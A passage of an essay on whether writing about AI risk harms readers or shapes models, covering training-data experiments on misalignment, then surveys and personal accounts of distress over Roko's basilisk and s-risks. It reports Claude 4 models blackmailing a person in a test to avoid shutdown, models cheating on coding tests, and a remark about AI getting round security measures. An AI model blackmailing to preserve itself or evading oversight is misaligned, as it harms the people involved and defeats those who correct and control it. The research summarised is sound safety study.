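The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of each question, half of them with the answers swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers made no documents for those, so they could test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

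All the models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The team also tried adding the synthetic text only in the last tenth of the original training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
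|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AI, last tenth | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad AI, very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good AI, last tenth | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Good AI, very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

In the best-known result, training on text about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. Most of that improvement survived post-training, and it carried over to the textbook questions. But random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show much of an inclination either way. The stronger evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is that text about badly behaved AI, added late in training, pushed the rate well above 50%, and that these models stayed worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

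Text about bad AI had a much smaller effect when it was spread throughout training. It raised the rate by six points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained this way did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The result weakens the case for blaming internet pessimism, because stories about bad AI are scattered through web text in much the same way.

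The filtering result is also hard to blame on pessimists, because the filter removed neutral and hopeful writing about AI as well as pessimistic writing. It even removed a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore shows that text about AI matters, but not which kind. After post-training, the gap was only four points.

To test whether the differences would last, the researchers trained the models on another 700 million tokens of quizzes and Python code, which hardly changed the models' rates. But when they trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four main models became broadly misaligned, and the good text did not really protect them.

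Some of the fall to 9% may have occurred because the synthetic documents closely matched the test. General stories about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. Results on the textbook questions only partly address this concern, since those questions offer the same kind of two-way choice about many of the same dangers. There was also only one training run per condition, at about $35,000 each, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

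### Do the effects last in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training, which could have hidden the differences between them.

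On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three chose the good action far more often than the earlier models had. In more realistic conversations, the good-AI and bad-AI copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. The good-AI copy did better in a blackmail scenario, while the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

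OpenAI replicated the effect in settings similar to the training text but did not find it in less similar ones. The company suggested that any text about alignment might make the subject more salient, which could make later training more effective. It used only 340 million tokens, late in training, so using more text or introducing it earlier might have a larger effect.

Anthropic found longer-lasting benefits. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a person in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this largely to expectations about AI that the models had absorbed from their original training text, most likely from science fiction. They concluded that safety training had failed to replace those expectations. They then trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution,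 Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from constitution documents lasted through further training.

The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) dropped the qualifier "most likely". Nobody retrained the model without the science fiction, so its role is still a guess. Stories about good AI could help even if stories about bad AI had never done any harm. Kutasov and colleagues also found a remedy that didn't involve stories. They trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour in three tests fell from 22% to almost nothing.

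The effects of descriptive text can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about an invented world in which AI dispatchers choose ships' crews by a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But if 164 of the examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, while still endorsing it in conversation.

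The same thing happened in reverse. A model trained on text about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and training it further on 164 contrary examples cut that to 46%. This study didn't use text about bad AI, but if such text works similarly, a small amount of later training could weaken its influence as easily as it weakened the charter's influence.

### Filtering, adding and writing less

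A developer worried about these effects could filter out text about bad AI, label it as bad so that the model learns to treat it differently, or add text about good AI. People could also write less about bad AI.

The experiments favour adding text about well-behaved AI over filtering out text about bad AI. Once Tice and colleagues had added good text throughout training, filtering made little further difference. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 16% with filtering and 13% without it. Filtering may be more useful for keeping specific knowledge from a model. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model that had never seen discussions of security measures would have to work out for itself how to get round them, and might make mistakes that expose what it is doing. The same reasoning would apply to a detailed account of which threats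 an AI system gives in to.

None of this is evidence that people should write less, because a writer controls only a tiny part of the training mix, while a developer can change all of it. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad-AI text to the main training stage. Matching that would take roughly 700,000 essays of 5,000 words (at about 7,000 tokens each), and the s-risk literature is far smaller. A small amount of text might still matter if it came late in training, but developers decide what goes there.

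Filtering also avoids the drawbacks of silence, because people, including the engineers who need to know what to filter, can still read a filtered essay. Even if everyone stopped writing, the old stories would stay online.

In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Martin Randall argued that it is hard to find a case in which writing warnings about AI was a mistake. If training on unfiltered text is safe, the warnings did no harm, and if it is dangerous, people need to hear about the danger. The warnings were a mistake only if the text would have been safe without them, and that stopped being possible once films like *2001* existed. His argument is mostly persuasive, but it treats the danger as all or nothing. If each additional story makes models slightly worse, writing another one still does some harm, even though *2001* already exists.

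Turner added a notice telling readers to intervene on AI training, not on human conversations. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. But he said this was an empirical question, and accepted that public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and most developers did nothing about it. At least one developer, Anthropic, says it has acted, using the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Another commenter suggested that site owners ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away so that worried writers can keep publishing, though a crawler can ignore the request.

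### From misbehaviour to cruelty

These tests mostly measure deception, power-seeking, blackmail and cheating. An AI that lies to avoid being shut down may be very dangerous, but that doesn't mean it would try to make anyone suffer. No published experiment seems to have varied the training text about torture, threats or s-risks and then tested whether the model became crueller or more likely to make threats.

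Tice and colleagues came closest to measuring cruelty, using a personality test that included questions about psychopathy. One question was whether it is all right to destroy the business of someone who has damaged yours. Before post-training, the model trained on text about good AI scored lower on psychopathy than both the ordinary model and the model trained on text about bad AI. Post-training removed most of these differences, and the researchers called the remaining ones inconclusive.

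The closest study to vary training text about suffering concerns animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated samples. Text can therefore change how a model reasons about suffering, at least temporarily, but the study did not test whether grim text would make a model cruel.

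One reason to worry more about cruelty than about ordinary misbehaviour is that a cruel model would more likely have learned the behaviour in training, since hurting people for its own sake helps with almost no goal. A capable model might work out for itself that avoiding shutdown is useful whatever its goal, or nearly so, without having read about a fictional AI like HAL. Essays about s-risks would still be an unlikely source of cruelty. They mostly explain in dry prose how suffering might come about and how to prevent it, while novels and history books are full of people who enjoy cruelty.

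An experiment could settle much of this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* already covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. Researchers could train one model on essays about s-risks, another on the same amount of text about extinction, and a third on stories about cruel AIs, then give each model chances to punish or threaten someone when doing so would hinder its own goals. If the s-risk essays made the model no crueler than the extinction text did, the fear of teaching AI to be cruel would be no reason to treat s-risks as a special case. Researchers could add this text at the very end of training, which would cost far less than training a model from scratch.

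## Surveys: how many people are distressed, and for how long

The oldest reason for keeping quiet about worst-case outcomes is that reading about them may distress people. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that he was banning discussion of the basilisk partly to spare people nightmares, but nobody had counted how many people were having them. Two later surveys give a rough idea of how common distress is. LessWrong users answered questions about the basilisk in 2016, and people in AI safety and similar fields answered questions in 2026 about how their work affected them.

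### Worry about the basilisk

The 2016 survey was a long questionnaire for LessWrong users and readers of related blogs. Its organiser gave the basilisk a whole section, because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation.

Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on Roko's argument, 75 (5.1%) called it correct. Another 339 said it was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions didn't apply, and the remaining 72% rejected it. Even 5.1% may be too high, because a few people in any large survey will agree with almost anything. The organiser regretted not measuring this with an absurd question, such as whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was.

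More people had felt anxious about the basilisk than believed the argument for it. Of 1,606 people, 331 (20.6%) had felt anxious about it at some point, although 189 of them said this was only because they worried about everything. At least 256 people had therefore been anxious about an argument they didn't fully accept. Some may have been frightened until they found the flaw, which would favour open discussion. Others may have stayed uneasy even though they thought the argument was wrong.

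Of 1,611 people asked whether they were worried at that moment, 89 (5.5%) said yes, including 60 who worried about everything. Respondents had already read several questions in a row about the basilisk and worry, which may have caused some of the worry they reported.

The most useful question was about the longest time people had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of all 1,518 | Share of the 804 who worried |
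|---|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% | |
| A few seconds | 237 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Of the 804 people who reported any worry, 711 (88%) worried for an hour or less. The organiser's write-up gives 93.8%, but that figure includes the 714 respondents who never worried. About 12% of worriers therefore worried for more than an hour, nearly twice the share the write-up implies.

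Thirteen people worried for a month or more, and four of them answered "years". A few joke answers could distort numbers this small, and the 13 may include some, since seven people claimed to have read all of a story that didn't exist. First-person accounts show that lasting fear does happen, though. If the figure is right, lasting worry is rare but could still affect many people, about 860 in every 100,000 similar readers.

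Far more people reported time spent worrying (53%) than anxiety (20.6%). At least 473 people gave a length of time without reporting any anxiety, even though the anxiety question covered "any sort". The duration question probably picked up something milder, since anyone who had briefly wondered whether the threat was real could answer "a few seconds" without having been afraid. A journalist could truthfully write that most respondents had worried about the basilisk, or that four in five had never been anxious about it. The share who worried for a day or more, about 6%, is probably a better guide to distress, because people don't usually spend a day on a passing thought.

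People with autism were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, and people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) were much more likely. People with schizophrenia seemed less likely, possibly because there were so few of them. These are only correlations, but OCD seems more likely to make people vulnerable to this fear than to result from it. Similarly, the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests that fears about AI and human survival may be stronger in people who find uncertainty hard to tolerate or tend to expect catastrophe. Most readers are therefore in less danger than an average rate would suggest, though a few are in more.

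### People who work on the problem

The people in the 2026 survey had chosen to work on frightening subjects. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, presented the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They didn't all work on AI. In its notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clearer Thinking also invited people who worked or had worked on problems such as climate change, animal welfare and global health.

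Among those who answered, 52% said psychological challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The median respondent chose six challenges from a list. The most common were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). But Greenberg said very few people seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

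Fear of their own or other people's death was a problem for 22% of respondents. Only about 9% mentioned it when describing their challenges in their own words. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, put the sample at about 80 people. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 22% from that many people would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 13% to 31%.

The challenges Greenberg described did not include fear of a fate worse than death. Someone distressed by s-risks might have chosen anxiety, hopelessness or fear of death, so we can't tell how many such people there were. The survey also measured harms better than benefits. Some respondents said their anxiety had fallen once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that they couldn't report that the work had made them feel better.

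### The subject or the job?

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what these results meant. One of them, zsolt kelly bene, doubted that work on existential risk was unusually harmful and compared the results with studies of early-career academics that a chatbot had found:

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students had work–life balance among their top five concerns |
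| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, and 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% of postdocs had symptoms of a depressive disorder, and 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
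| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The commenter added that people have a motive to blame the subject for their distress, since it is more flattering to attribute suffering to the importance of your work than to long hours and competition for status.

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Choosing "anxiety or worry" from a list is much easier than meeting the threshold for a disorder, so the 54% doesn't show that Greenberg's respondents were more anxious than postdocs. On clinical symptoms, the closest thing to a common measure, his respondents look healthier than the PhD students. This is some evidence that the subject isn't exceptionally damaging, though the sample is small.

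Another user drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academics have low pay and little job security, the user argued, while AI safety is well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the subject itself is probably hurting them.

In reply, zsolt kelly bene argued that much of the field has the same pressures. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, according to one estimate that is probably too low. Training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, found that three of the 18 people it traced from one cohort were unemployed five months after their extended funding ended. Even when funding is plentiful, people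 who have to reapply for it every few months don't have security.

A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, run by a local community organiser, also suggests that the job is a source of distress. Twenty of them hoped to work in AI safety but didn't yet. The biggest obstacles respondents reported were a shortage of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 said they felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes, and 83% reported negative emotions at least that often. But the question about emotions gave low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure as examples. Those are feelings about a career, so we can't tell from the answers how many people were frightened by what they were working on.

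Ordinary working conditions probably explain most of the distress in Greenberg's survey. The most common complaints would be familiar to people in many ambitious jobs, while fear of death, the complaint most clearly linked to AI risk, was among the least common. But the subject can make the job worse. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few years will find it harder to take a weekend off, and may feel, as one respondent put it, that "no amount of work registers as enough". A survey would not distinguish that person's burnout from burnout caused by ordinary overwork.

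Comparing people who work on different causes would help separate the two explanations. If the subject matters a great deal, people working on extinction risk should be more distressed than people in global health with similar contracts and hours. Greenberg's survey included both kinds of work, but 80 people are too few to divide this way.

### What the public fears

Polls of the general public are much larger, but they mostly concern other fears. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026) reports that 53% of 2,201 American adults were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. This figure doesn't distinguish worry about being replaced by a chatbot from worry about the end of the world.

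When pollsters ask about specific fears of AI, people mostly cite work and politics. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. Job loss was also the main fear in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans commissioned by Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the next Chapman survey, Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change.

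Many people who believe AI could cause human extinction don't seem very troubled by it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. More than nine in ten of these people left AI out of their top two issues. If a quarter of the electorate were very distressed about AI, more of them would presumably have listed it, though voters may leave out a frightening issue because they think politicians can't fix it.

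Some people who tell pollsters they fear extinction may mainly fear a painful death. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans and found that most participants pictured extinction as a catastrophe involving a great deal of suffering, and that they considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one. To tell these fears apart, pollsters would need to ask separately about a quick death for everyone, a slow and painful one, and survival in misery.

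Some surveys ask about suffering, but usually that of machines, and their questions are about what people believe or value. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers whether an AI system able to feel pain could ever exist. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked the public about the treatment of sentient AI and about extinction, which 48% agreed AI was likely to cause. Someone can think that a machine could suffer without being frightened by the thought of it happening on a vast scale. None of these results gives a rate of distress about outcomes worse than extinction, so the basilisk figures are still the closest thing to one.

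A badly worded questionnaire can also make almost everyone look distressed about AI. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of participants had a fear of death, and links this to rapid advances in AI. But one of the statements in the questionnaire was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." It doesn't mention AI, so people could agree with it for unrelated reasons.

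### The people who don't answer

All the surveys of these communities relied on volunteers, who can differ greatly from everyone else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The audience answered more than two years later and was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

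Greenberg's survey was open to the same problem, since the invitation said it was about psychological challenges. Suppose 200 people in a field of 1,000 are struggling. If 20% of them respond, along with 5% of the others, the survey gets 40 answers from each group. Half the respondents are struggling, compared with a fifth of the field. The survey could also underestimate distress if the people who are worst off are too exhausted to respond.

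The basilisk was one topic among many in the 2016 survey, so it was less of a reason to take part. Some frightened respondents may have skipped the basilisk section, but probably not many did, because only eight people declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk and then answered the first question after the section, which was about depression. The survey could not count people who quit at the basilisk section, or who saw what the survey covered and never started.

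People who had already left are the hardest to find. The 2016 survey reached some who had drifted away from LessWrong itself. Only 13% of respondents to a question about the site read it regularly, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the same crowd. But anyone who had cut off the whole community to escape the idea would probably not have seen the survey. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left their field, but a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly reaches people who still read it.

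A small group of badly affected people who left the community could change the estimates a lot. If as many people had left as answered the 2016 question about duration, and the leavers were ten times as likely to have worried for a month or more, the overall share would be nearly 5% instead of 0.9%. Most people would still have worried briefly or not at all.

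## First-person accounts of severe distress

Surveys tend to miss the people who are worst affected, but some of them have written about what happened to them. The fullest account is by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, who had a psychotic break later in 2017 and believed she was creating hell. LessWrong's moderators more often see new users who are frightened of acausal extortion and keep asking whether they are safe from it.

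### A MIRI researcher's breakdown

Taylor published two essays on LessWrong in late 2021. The first, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), was mostly about secrecy and social pressure at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Some readers thought she had left out the real causes of her illness. She replied with *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), which deals more directly with worst-case outcomes.

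In it she wrote that thinking about AI torturing people was part of her job, though her evidence for this was indirect. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, and people there considered such scenarios unlikely but bad enough to affect strategy. Yudkowsky had written about an AI whose goals are the exact reverse of ours. A colleague talked about an AI that learns from people that consciousness matters but misses most of what makes life worth living, and so fills the world with terrible lives. MIRI also worked on mathematical models of agents that commit to threats, and kept the details secret.

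Taylor took these ideas further. If someone might build the worst possible AI, it seemed important to her to imagine being that person so that she could avoid becoming them. She also worried that if she had any malice in her, she couldn't be sure she wouldn't act on it at the last moment. She wrote that she was under constant extreme stress, which blurred the line between real and imagined situations.

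She left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took a psychedelic drug, lost three nights' sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week. She came to believe that she might have started a third world war and that anything she did would hurt the people around her, and for days at a time she hardly moved. According to her first essay, she then spent one to two weeks in intensive psychiatric care and two more weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterwards.

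Taylor put most of the blame on being unable, most of the time, to talk about the frightening ideas she was exposed to. The exposure itself "was not the main problem," she wrote. MIRI had told its researchers not to ask each other about their work, because being asked would have forced anyone on a secret project to admit it. A colleague told her that the pieces needed to build an AGI were probably already available, and encouraged her to work out how they fitted together without any hints. The colleague has since replied that they hadn't thought this very likely and hadn't expected a working design. Taylor couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information she needed was secret too. Since then, she has felt calmer and healthier the more she has been able to talk about what happened.

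Taylor's testimony is evidence against norms of silence, but most of the secrecy she described had a different purpose from the norms about s-risks. MIRI was mainly trying not to speed up AI development. Only the work on extortion was secret for reasons similar to those behind the basilisk ban. Taylor described no rule against telling a friend or a doctor that she was afraid of creating hell, although she felt moral and social pressure not to talk about her situation.

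### What commenters disputed

Nobody seems to doubt that Taylor was seriously ill. The argument was about whether her work had made her so.

One commenter on *Occupational Infohazards* went through it claim by claim and rejected the idea that working on AI strategy requires imagining torture. The commenter argued that a researcher can treat s-risks as one factor among many without picturing them in detail, and did not believe that anyone at MIRI had asked the essayist to do so. The comment quotes a version of the essay in which she called imagining herself as the creator of the worst AI "another part of my job". The essay now calls this an implication of the models people were discussing, which is a weaker and probably fairer claim.

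Taylor had also called her delusion a natural extension of her work. A MIRI employee in a non-technical role objected that few people who know about the idea of an AI hell come to fear creating one, and guessed the share was at most 5%. When another commenter made a similar point, Taylor answered that her account showed how one thought had led to the next, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. These positions are compatible, because an idea can lead one person into a delusion by steps that make sense in hindsight and still leave nearly everyone else unharmed.

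Drugs and lack of sleep are the most obvious alternative explanation. They came immediately before the hallucinations, while the job had ended months earlier. Taylor noted that sleep deprivation is a common cause of psychosis, and thought that a medicine she took to help her sleep had made things worse. In her first essay, she wrote that she had been using psychedelics to try to fix several deep problems at once, an attempt she called overly ambitious.

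Taylor's work could still explain what her delusions were about. People who become psychotic often build their delusions from what is around them, so a devout person may fear the devil, and someone who has spent two years among people discussing reversed AIs may fear that she is building hell. Taylor made a similar point, writing that an ordinary patient's fantasy of being the devil would have no connection with reality, whereas hers followed naturally from her daily surroundings. But she might have become psychotic anyway, with delusions about something else.

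Some of the material came from books outside AI research, which a rule against discussing s-risks would not have removed. Taylor had been reading a psychotherapist's book about evil, and *Unsong*, a serial novel with a chapter set in hell that she found particularly disturbing. Other LessWrong users have reported milder reactions of this kind to fiction. One had always thought hell absurdly improbable, but it felt more likely after they read the sermon about it in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*.

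Taylor argued that ordinary companies also traumatise their staff, so either her problems were common in professional life or MIRI was an unusually harmful employer. A commenter pointed out that the problems might have come from outside her work. Others argued about which individuals were responsible, but Taylor thought structural causes mattered so much that dividing responsibility among individuals was partly meaningless. She said she was tracing causes rather than assigning blame, and that she was not calling it wrong to think about worst-case AI scenarios or to encourage others to do so.

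### One frightened user a month

Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's moderators, described the more common kind of case in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Arnold, 2023). About once a month, a new user who was worried about the basilisk or something like it posted about their fears. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would then ask about a special case the explanation hadn't covered.

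In Arnold's experience, no amount of explanation fully satisfied these people. They still wondered whether they had misunderstood something and remained vulnerable, so they looked for a better explanation. He suspected that many of them were caught in an anxiety loop, in which worrying about the subject mostly kept the worry going. He suggested that they consider why they thought about it so much. The question might be important, or they might just find it interesting. They might also be in a spiral that no longer had much to do with finding the answer, or they might already have been anxious for an unrelated reason and attached the feeling to this subject.

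Arnold said that to make a specific deal with a future AI, a person would have to simulate it in great detail, which would take something closer to a planet-sized brain than a human one. He also relayed researcher Andrew Critch's suggestion that very advanced civilisations would have more efficient ways to reach agreements than simulating each other, and would probably deal with many others at once under shared norms. On that view, a human would be more like a child in a room full of adults, not all of them friendly, than a hostage alone with a kidnapper.

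He hoped that anxious readers would find this a healthier thing to think about. At least one found it more frightening, because it seemed to mean that distant beings could deal with people without simulating them. That reader had been thinking about such threats for about ten months and had recently spent several days reading about them to try to face the fear. Another commenter agreed that the threats probably don't work on humans today, but worried that this argument would no longer apply once advanced AI exists. The comment was an honest contribution to an unsettled question, but it also raised the kind of exception that frightened readers tend to look for.

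Arnold admitted that he didn't know what worked, and had never seen anyone go from being really worried to not being worried. But he knew roughly 100 people who took the theory seriously and got on with their lives. This suggests that people can believe the subject is real and important without it making them ill, although those who did become ill may have left his circle.

### Reassurance and the anxiety loop

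Psychologists have described a similar loop in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted thoughts and carry out rituals to relieve the anxiety. Asking for reassurance can be one of these rituals. According to Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, the relief is temporary, and the habit helps keep the disorder going in the long run because the person never discovers that the feared event would not have happened even without the reassurance. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes how the relief tends to make the person more likely to ask again, how many people come to doubt the answer, and how repeated questions tend to strain relationships, so that later answers get worse.

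This is close to what Arnold saw. A worried user gets a careful reply, feels better for an evening, then thinks of a loophole. By the fifth loophole the volunteers are tired and their replies are short, which the user may take as a sign that nobody has a good answer.

Haciomeroglu gave questionnaires to 53 people with OCD and 591 university students and staff. Among the patients, those with more severe symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance. The patients also scored higher on average for beliefs about the importance of thoughts and the need to control them (4.5, compared with 3.0 in the other group). The basilisk fits such beliefs unusually well, since its premise is that merely having a certain thought can put you in danger. Someone who believes in it has a reason to treat each unpleasant thought as a new mistake instead of letting it pass, and to check whether the thought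 was detailed enough to put them in danger.

One of Arnold's arguments could make this worse. He wrote that either acausal threats are dangerous, so thinking about them is harmful, or they aren't, so worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This is sensible and may help a reader who is only mildly worried, but the first half gives an obsessive reader reason to think their thoughts may be dangerous. The advice that follows, to think about something else, is also difficult for that reader to use. Haciomeroglu lists thought suppression and distraction, alongside checking and washing, as habits that bring only temporary relief. A walk with a friend is good for almost anyone, but it may just be another ritual if the reader goes in order to drive out a thought and checks on the way home whether it has gone.

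Haciomeroglu describes earlier research in which people with OCD felt less anxious after getting reassurance but more inclined to ask again. Their urge to ask was even greater when nobody would reassure them, so refusing to answer isn't a cure either. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, patients described seeking reassurance as time-consuming and hard to resist. That study distinguishes seeking reassurance from seeking support. A friend can offer support by saying "this sounds horrible, come and have dinner" without giving another opinion on whether the threat is real.

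A standard treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, asks patients to face the feared thought without performing the ritual. The reasoning is that rituals keep people from learning to tolerate their anxiety, as *The Mediating Effect of Reassurance-Seeking Behavior on the Influence of Viral Anxiety* explains. For someone afraid of the basilisk, this might mean leaving the thought "perhaps I've already imagined it in too much detail" unanswered and not searching online for reassurance. It would not mean reading more decision theory, which could easily become a ritual.

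Seeking reassurance can become a problem even when the fear has some basis. The same study looked at medical students during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that reassurance-seeking helped explain the link between anxiety about the virus and obsession with it. This matters for s-risks because an honest adviser can't tell a frightened reader that the chance is zero.

The comparison with OCD has limits. Most frightened readers have probably never had a diagnosis, and some may have another disorder or none. Nobody seems to have tested exposure therapy on people who fear acausal extortion. Applying any of this to someone in Taylor's condition would also be a mistake, since psychosis needs different treatment.

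### Does silence protect frightened readers?

During the ban, frightened readers who couldn't discuss the basilisk on LessWrong emailed RationalWiki instead. The person who started RationalWiki's article about it later said that these readers were obsessed with the idea even though they knew it was silly. That person wrote the article because they couldn't keep answering readers individually, and said no such emails had arrived since. The emails may have stopped because the article gave readers what they needed, or because they found somewhere else to ask. The ban did not protect these readers, who had already heard the idea.

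Open discussion hasn't ended the problem. More than seven years after LessWrong lifted the ban, when anyone could find several explanations of why the basilisk fails, Arnold was still seeing one case a month. The people who wrote to RationalWiki already knew the idea was silly, so their distress probably didn't come from a lack of good arguments.

More recent posts by readers frightened of s-risks follow a similar pattern. The writer has usually been preoccupied for weeks or months. They accept that the outcome is unlikely, but think its severity outweighs any small probability, and ask whether anybody can rule it out completely, which nobody can. In one exchange, a commenter tried to help by putting the probability at around one in a million. The frightened reader replied with a scenario the commenter hadn't seriously considered, and the commenter conceded that the chance was higher, which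 is unlikely to have reassured the reader.

Other replies in such threads seem more useful. People have suggested slowing down and letting the body calm before thinking further, and have offered to talk on the phone. A graduate student in clinical psychology who had come through a period of worry about s-risks offered to talk to another user and recommend reading on therapy. A reader who was sleeping badly realized the cause was reading a book about existential risk at bedtime, and slept well again after putting it away. People can help in these ways without settling how likely the outcome is, as long as the frightened person is able to say what they are afraid of.

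Taylor also raised the harder case of people in the wider community who had died by suicide. She believed that others avoided looking into the circumstances because they regarded them as an information hazard. She thought this was a mistake, because knowing how someone with similar ideas became ill, and how others recovered, can help people protect themselves. The commenter who went through her essay found almost no evidence of concealment, and pointed out that people generally dislike discussing suicide, particularly when the person was not a public figure. That probably explains most of the silence. Her point about learning from people who recovered still seems right, and survivors can give such accounts without anyone publicising the details of a death.

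Silence may spare people who have never come across the idea from worrying about it, but how much it helps depends on how easily they would find the idea elsewhere. In 2010, finding it might have been difficult for someone who didn't read LessWrong. Now the basilisk has encyclopedia articles and has appeared in celebrity news, so a forum's silence mostly means that its members hear about the idea from somebody else.

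### Bans, warnings, answers and care

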